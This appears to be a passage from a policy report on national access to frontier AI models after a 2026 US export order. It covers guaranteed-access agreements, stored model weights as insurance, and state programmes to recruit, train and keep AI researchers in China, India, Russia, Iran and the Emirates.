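Whether a weaker model is enough depends on how much better a frontier model would do the job. Translation, customer service and office work seldom need the best model in the world, and according to the Stanford memo, governments have rarely worked out which of their uses do. Cyber defence, the use that the June order cut off, probably does, because a defender with a weaker model may miss what an attacker with a stronger one finds.

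A downloaded model becomes outdated, and its user depends on the developer to publish the next one. China's draft export controls are lenient towards open-source releases, but Beijing could change that policy as abruptly as Washington changed its own. Herald Business reported in June that China planned to restrict outflows of technology, talent and data from July, and described the Chinese and American measures as parts of a new "AI border".

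Because China offers a substitute, excluded states probably have a weaker case for building their own models. India had less reason to hurry its own rocket engine while it could launch on Russian ones, and a ministry that can download a good model for free will struggle to justify spending billions on a slightly worse one. South Korea is building its own models anyway and uses the ones it could have downloaded as its benchmark.

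### Whether sovereign AI is hedging

Most sovereign AI is not hedging, because no rule forbids South Korea or India from training a frontier model and neither would be penalized for doing so. They fall short because they lack money, chips and people. Lee is trying to reach the frontier with a Korean model that has world-leading performance.

The nearest nuclear parallel is Narang's insurance hedger, a state that shortens its path to a weapon in case its protector leaves. South Korea has a similar motive: it buys American models and cooperates with their maker, but builds its own in case the supply stops. However, an insurance hedger stops short of building the weapon partly to avoid losing its protector, and Washington has not asked Seoul for comparable restraint on AI.

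That could change. If the three-tier rule had survived, a middle-tier state that stayed within its chip quota while training engineers and building power stations to run more chips would have been hedging in the strict sense. The same would be true under a treaty that capped training compute. Since latent capability does not depend on intent, the data centres governments are now building as insurance would shorten their breakout time from the first day of such a treaty.

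These programmes are incomplete insurance because nearly all of them run on American chips. A state with such a programme is still better off than one that only rents a model. An order can cut off a rented model within hours, but processors a state owns keep working after the supplier refuses to sell more, and they lose value over years.

### What guaranteed access would have to promise

Governments might not want this insurance if they could rely on American models. Forethought suggests that governments host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, use the models so widely that cutting off access would be expensive, and invest in the developers. Chatham House describes such alignment as quick and cheap, but warns that the larger partner's priorities may shift.

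A developer cannot give the guarantee alone. Less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen countries, and it cut them off the day the US government ordered it to. The guarantee would have to come from the US government and bind later administrations, which in practice means a statute or a treaty. Participants at the Stanford workshop doubted that other countries would trust even that, and thought mutual leverage would matter more than assurances.

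The 1988 agreement that let Japan reprocess American-supplied nuclear fuel is an example of a believable promise. It ran for thirty years and allowed consent to be suspended only to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to national security. A similar agreement for AI would have to cover new models as they appear, since the June order did not apply to older ones. It would also need a notice period and a duty to consult, because neglect was the main cause of harm to allies in June.

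No American government would give up the power to withdraw a dangerous model, and Anthropic supports such a power under a transparent process set by law. An exception for such withdrawals would be easier to accept if it applied equally to American customers. Under an equal-treatment clause, foreign partners would have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, when the American organisations did.

Washington would want something in return, and the Stanford memo suggests commitments on safety and security. But it warns that talk of catastrophic risks rarely persuades governments that worry more about jobs and dependence. It also predicts that the bargain will work best with countries that have something to offer, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, which leaves out the poorest countries.

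A promise of access is most convincing if the customer keeps something valuable when the supplier breaks it, such as a copy of the model's weights in a data centre on the customer's own soil. The United States would be reluctant to hand over its newest weights, because a thief or a hostile government could copy them and strip out the safeguards. It might agree to store the previous generation abroad as a reserve, much as a country keeps spare reactor fuel. The reserve would lose its value within a year or two unless Washington updated it, which it could refuse to do each time.

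## State programmes to recruit and keep AI researchers

Stored model weights go out of date, so a state that cannot rely on getting new ones needs people who can train replacements. Export controls also affect researchers less than any other part of latent capability, because a supplier cannot take back what an engineer learned in its laboratories. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the early 1970s, then went home and used its designs in Pakistan's enrichment programme. Researchers can mostly choose where to live, so governments compete for them with grants, visas and jobs, and China also limits their ability to leave.

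### Rules on foreign staff

American law controls some of what foreigners learn at work. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally treated as having exported it to that person's home country. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, chipmakers, aircraft makers and universities have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades by deciding in advance which employees may see which technology. Nationals of partner countries can see some controlled technology without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so their employer must apply for a licence for each person and keep them off the controlled work until it receives a decision.

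The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models they could no longer use. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect a smaller share, because many of them must by now be citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules treat as Americans.

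Just Security argues that excluding foreigners would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. This is plausible, but the article gives no count of departures, and an eighteen-day order was too short to cause many. The most famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then stopped him from leaving until 1955 in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. He then returned to China and led its missile programme.

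Restrictions on what work people may do abroad can also hurt the excluded state directly. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Chinese factories within days. The rule worked because the engineers were subject to American law, so it would not work on a Chinese researcher who has already gone home.

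### Grants, pay and visas

China began its first large recruitment schemes in 2006, and in 2008 it launched the Thousand Talents programme, which offered scientists abroad money to work in China. A version for researchers under 40, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010. American lawmakers came to see the schemes as a cover for espionage, and China has since recruited more quietly through a successor called Qiming. The Economist reports that Qiming offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

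In January 2023 *Science* published an evaluation of the Young Thousand Talents scheme by Yanbo Wang of the University of Hong Kong, Dongbo Shi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others. The recruits were strong researchers, but as a group they had published less before returning than scientists in the top category. Once in China they published more, in journals of every rank. Most of the gain came in papers on which they were the last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and it was concentrated among recruits who were good but not the best. Wang, Shi and their colleagues attribute the gain to larger budgets and teams. Wang told Axios, in *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), that policymakers would have to work out which tools help to recruit and keep talent.

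The scheme therefore gave China more research from people who were ready to run a laboratory but perhaps could not get one abroad. It was less able to attract people who already had one there. The study covers science and engineering in general, and AI researchers are probably harder to recruit, because American companies offered a few leading ones packages worth over $100 million in 2025, which no government salary can match. AI researchers also need chips, and Chinese cities including Shanghai subsidise access to them with vouchers for renting compute.

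In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without an employer's sponsorship. A few weeks earlier President Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled staff. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, contradicting another court's December decision, according to AIP's *The Week of June 15, 2026* (2026). The K visa looks well timed, but China has had little success in attracting foreigners. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* notes that very few non-Chinese researchers joined that scheme. China has also made short visits easier, and by February 2026 citizens of 50 countries could enter without a visa, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Expands Cross-Border Policies to Boost Exchange of Talents and International Travel*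 (2025).

### Training at home and the case of DeepSeek

Most of China's AI researchers trained in China, so the state did not need to recruit them from abroad. About two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share. In 2025, nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, were Chinese.

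The developer DeepSeek is the usual example. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. Only 24 per cent had American ties, and 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the United States. Their June 2026 extension of the study, for the Hoover Institution, covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked and studied only in China.

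The study identifies a key team of 31 DeepSeek researchers who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have had wholly Chinese careers. This seems to contradict Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which describes a team "entirely educated in China", and The Economist's finding that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. The accounts may be compatible, since a researcher who spends a year abroad as a visiting student gains a foreign affiliation but no degree. Many of the key researchers still learned something about how foreign laboratories work.

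Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China. A sample of its authors will always contain many returnees, whatever share of Chinese researchers abroad goes home.

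*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. The ten in China were few but important, because two of them founded companies. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models that developers worldwide now download.

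Newer arrivals may be less likely to stay. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI at Stanford University, reports that over 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the figure was about 83 per cent as of 2023.

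### Permission to leave

China has started restricting its researchers' travel to keep them. The controls reached DeepSeek early in 2026, and by May the authorities had extended them to other private companies, where employers asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Staff doing strategically important AI work at firms such as Alibaba now need official approval to travel abroad. These reports come from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify them.

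On 15 September China brought in public rules that let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travellers. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave, even for short trips.

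China has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and senior staff of state companies, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk notes. Extending the limits to private AI companies suggests that officials now regard their employees as a strategic asset. Officials were also alarmed when the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April.

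Exit limits may make China's latent capability more secure in the short run by keeping valuable researchers in the country, but they could hurt recruitment later. Bloomberg warns that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. A professor in California who is thinking of returning to China also has to consider whether the authorities would let their family out again.

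### Where leading researchers work

The most widely used counts of AI researchers are based on who publishes at NeurIPS. The think tank MacroPolo produced such counts for 2019 and 2022, and The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a sample of 600 papers from 2025.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
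| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share working there | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Just Security reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work in the United States. This figure is probably a mistake or describes a narrower group, because Sheehan and Zhuang report 56 per cent for 2019, when the American share was larger than it is now.

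The table exaggerates China's position at the frontier. The Economist concedes that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work for companies that publish little. Students also make up about 47 per cent of China's AI researchers, against roughly 30 per cent in the West. The American total depends heavily on people educated in China, since around 35 per cent of the authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, as many as have an American one.

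### Russia, Iran, India and the Emirates

Sanctioned states usually lose researchers. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 information technology specialists, a tenth of the sector's workforce, had left the country that year. The government had offered cheap mortgages and exemption from conscription to those who stayed. Sanctions, the exit of foreign employers, the war and the mobilisation of September 2022 all gave people reasons to leave, and the exemption suggests that officials thought the war and mobilisation mattered most. Iran has trained excellent mathematicians and engineers for decades and lost many of them to foreign universities, including Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal. The Economist counted ten top AI researchers in Russia and six in Iran, compared with 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United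 States.

India has also lost AI researchers, although it never faced comparable sanctions in AI. In 2019 about 11 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in India. The Economist counts only 28 top researchers working in India now. The government's VAIBHAV fellowships pay scientists of Indian origin abroad to spend a month or two a year at an Indian institution, which suggests that it does not expect most of them to move back.

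The United Arab Emirates also has 28, with less than a hundredth of India's population. It founded a university devoted to AI in Abu Dhabi in 2019, and AI World names the university among the institutions outside China and the United States that stand out at NeurIPS. The Emirates reached its position by paying foreigners to come. Hiring them adds to its latent capability quickly, but people who came for the salary can leave in a crisis, when the state would need them most.

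These comparisons suggest that exclusion matters less than whether a country has good jobs for researchers. Russia and Iran lost researchers under sanctions, India lost them without any, and China has gained them while the United States restricted its access to chips.

### Why more of them stay in China

The timing counts against chip controls as the main cause of the rise. The share of China-educated authors who worked in China rose by 21 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by ten over the next three years. Authors submitted their papers for the 2022 conference that May, five months before the first broad American controls on AI chips. By then, recruitment schemes had been running for well over a decade.

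The controls could even discourage researchers from returning, since those who need thousands of advanced chips can get them more easily in California. But the controls have also pushed Chinese companies to design chips and rewrite software in China, which creates jobs for other specialists. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

American treatment of Chinese students and scientists is a more plausible influence on where they work than American chip policy. From 2018 the government delayed or restricted visas for Chinese students and prosecuted Chinese-born scientists in cases that often failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese. Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute that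 the United States has gained greatly from Chinese students and stands to lose by turning them away. The effect of these policies is hard to isolate because the pandemic cut flights and closed borders in some of the same years.

Researchers give mixed reasons for moving. The Economist interviewed some who had returned to China or moved between China and America, and they cited a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some still thought American research was better, and some disliked the long hours at Chinese firms. People rarely move for one reason, and those who felt unwelcome in America may find it easier to cite family.

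Several comparisons could provide better evidence. For years the United States awarded many H-1B visas by lottery, so winners and losers differed only by luck. If far more losers than winners are now in China, visas affect where researchers work. Universities are exempt from the quota, so this test would cover only company staff. In 2020 the United States also barred graduate students with links to certain Chinese universities that work with the armed forces. A study could compare the careers of graduates from those universities with those of graduates from similar universities that the ban did not cover. To isolate the effect of chip controls, it could compare specialists who train large models with theorists, who need little compute, before and after October 2022. To isolate the effect of pay, it could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Data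 from 2026 onwards will be harder to use, because a researcher who stays in China may lack permission to leave.

### Counting people when AI does research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, which makes a count of researchers less informative. If AI agents do their share of the work in negligible time, a researcher who can delegate 60 per cent of it gets 2.5 times as much done, and one who can delegate 80 per cent gets five times as much. If Chinese researchers could delegate 60 per cent and American ones 80 per cent, the 2,152 researchers in China in The Economist's count would do the work of 5,380, while the smaller group of 1,810 in the United States would do the work of 9,050.

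The figures are invented, and two things complicate them. Agents run on chips, the input that suppliers can withhold most easily, so a country's capability depends more on chips as agents do more of the research. A state under chip controls would then get less from its good universities than it does today. But an excluded state can download open-weight models and use them as research assistants, which reduces the gap as long as those models stay close to the frontier.

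Only the few people who have run the largest training jobs and know why they fail remain hard to replace, and conference papers are a poor way to find them. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the 483 contributors OpenAI credited for GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution. Similar counts for each company would measure a state's latent capability better than its total number of researchers, but Chinese and American companies have good reasons not to publish them.
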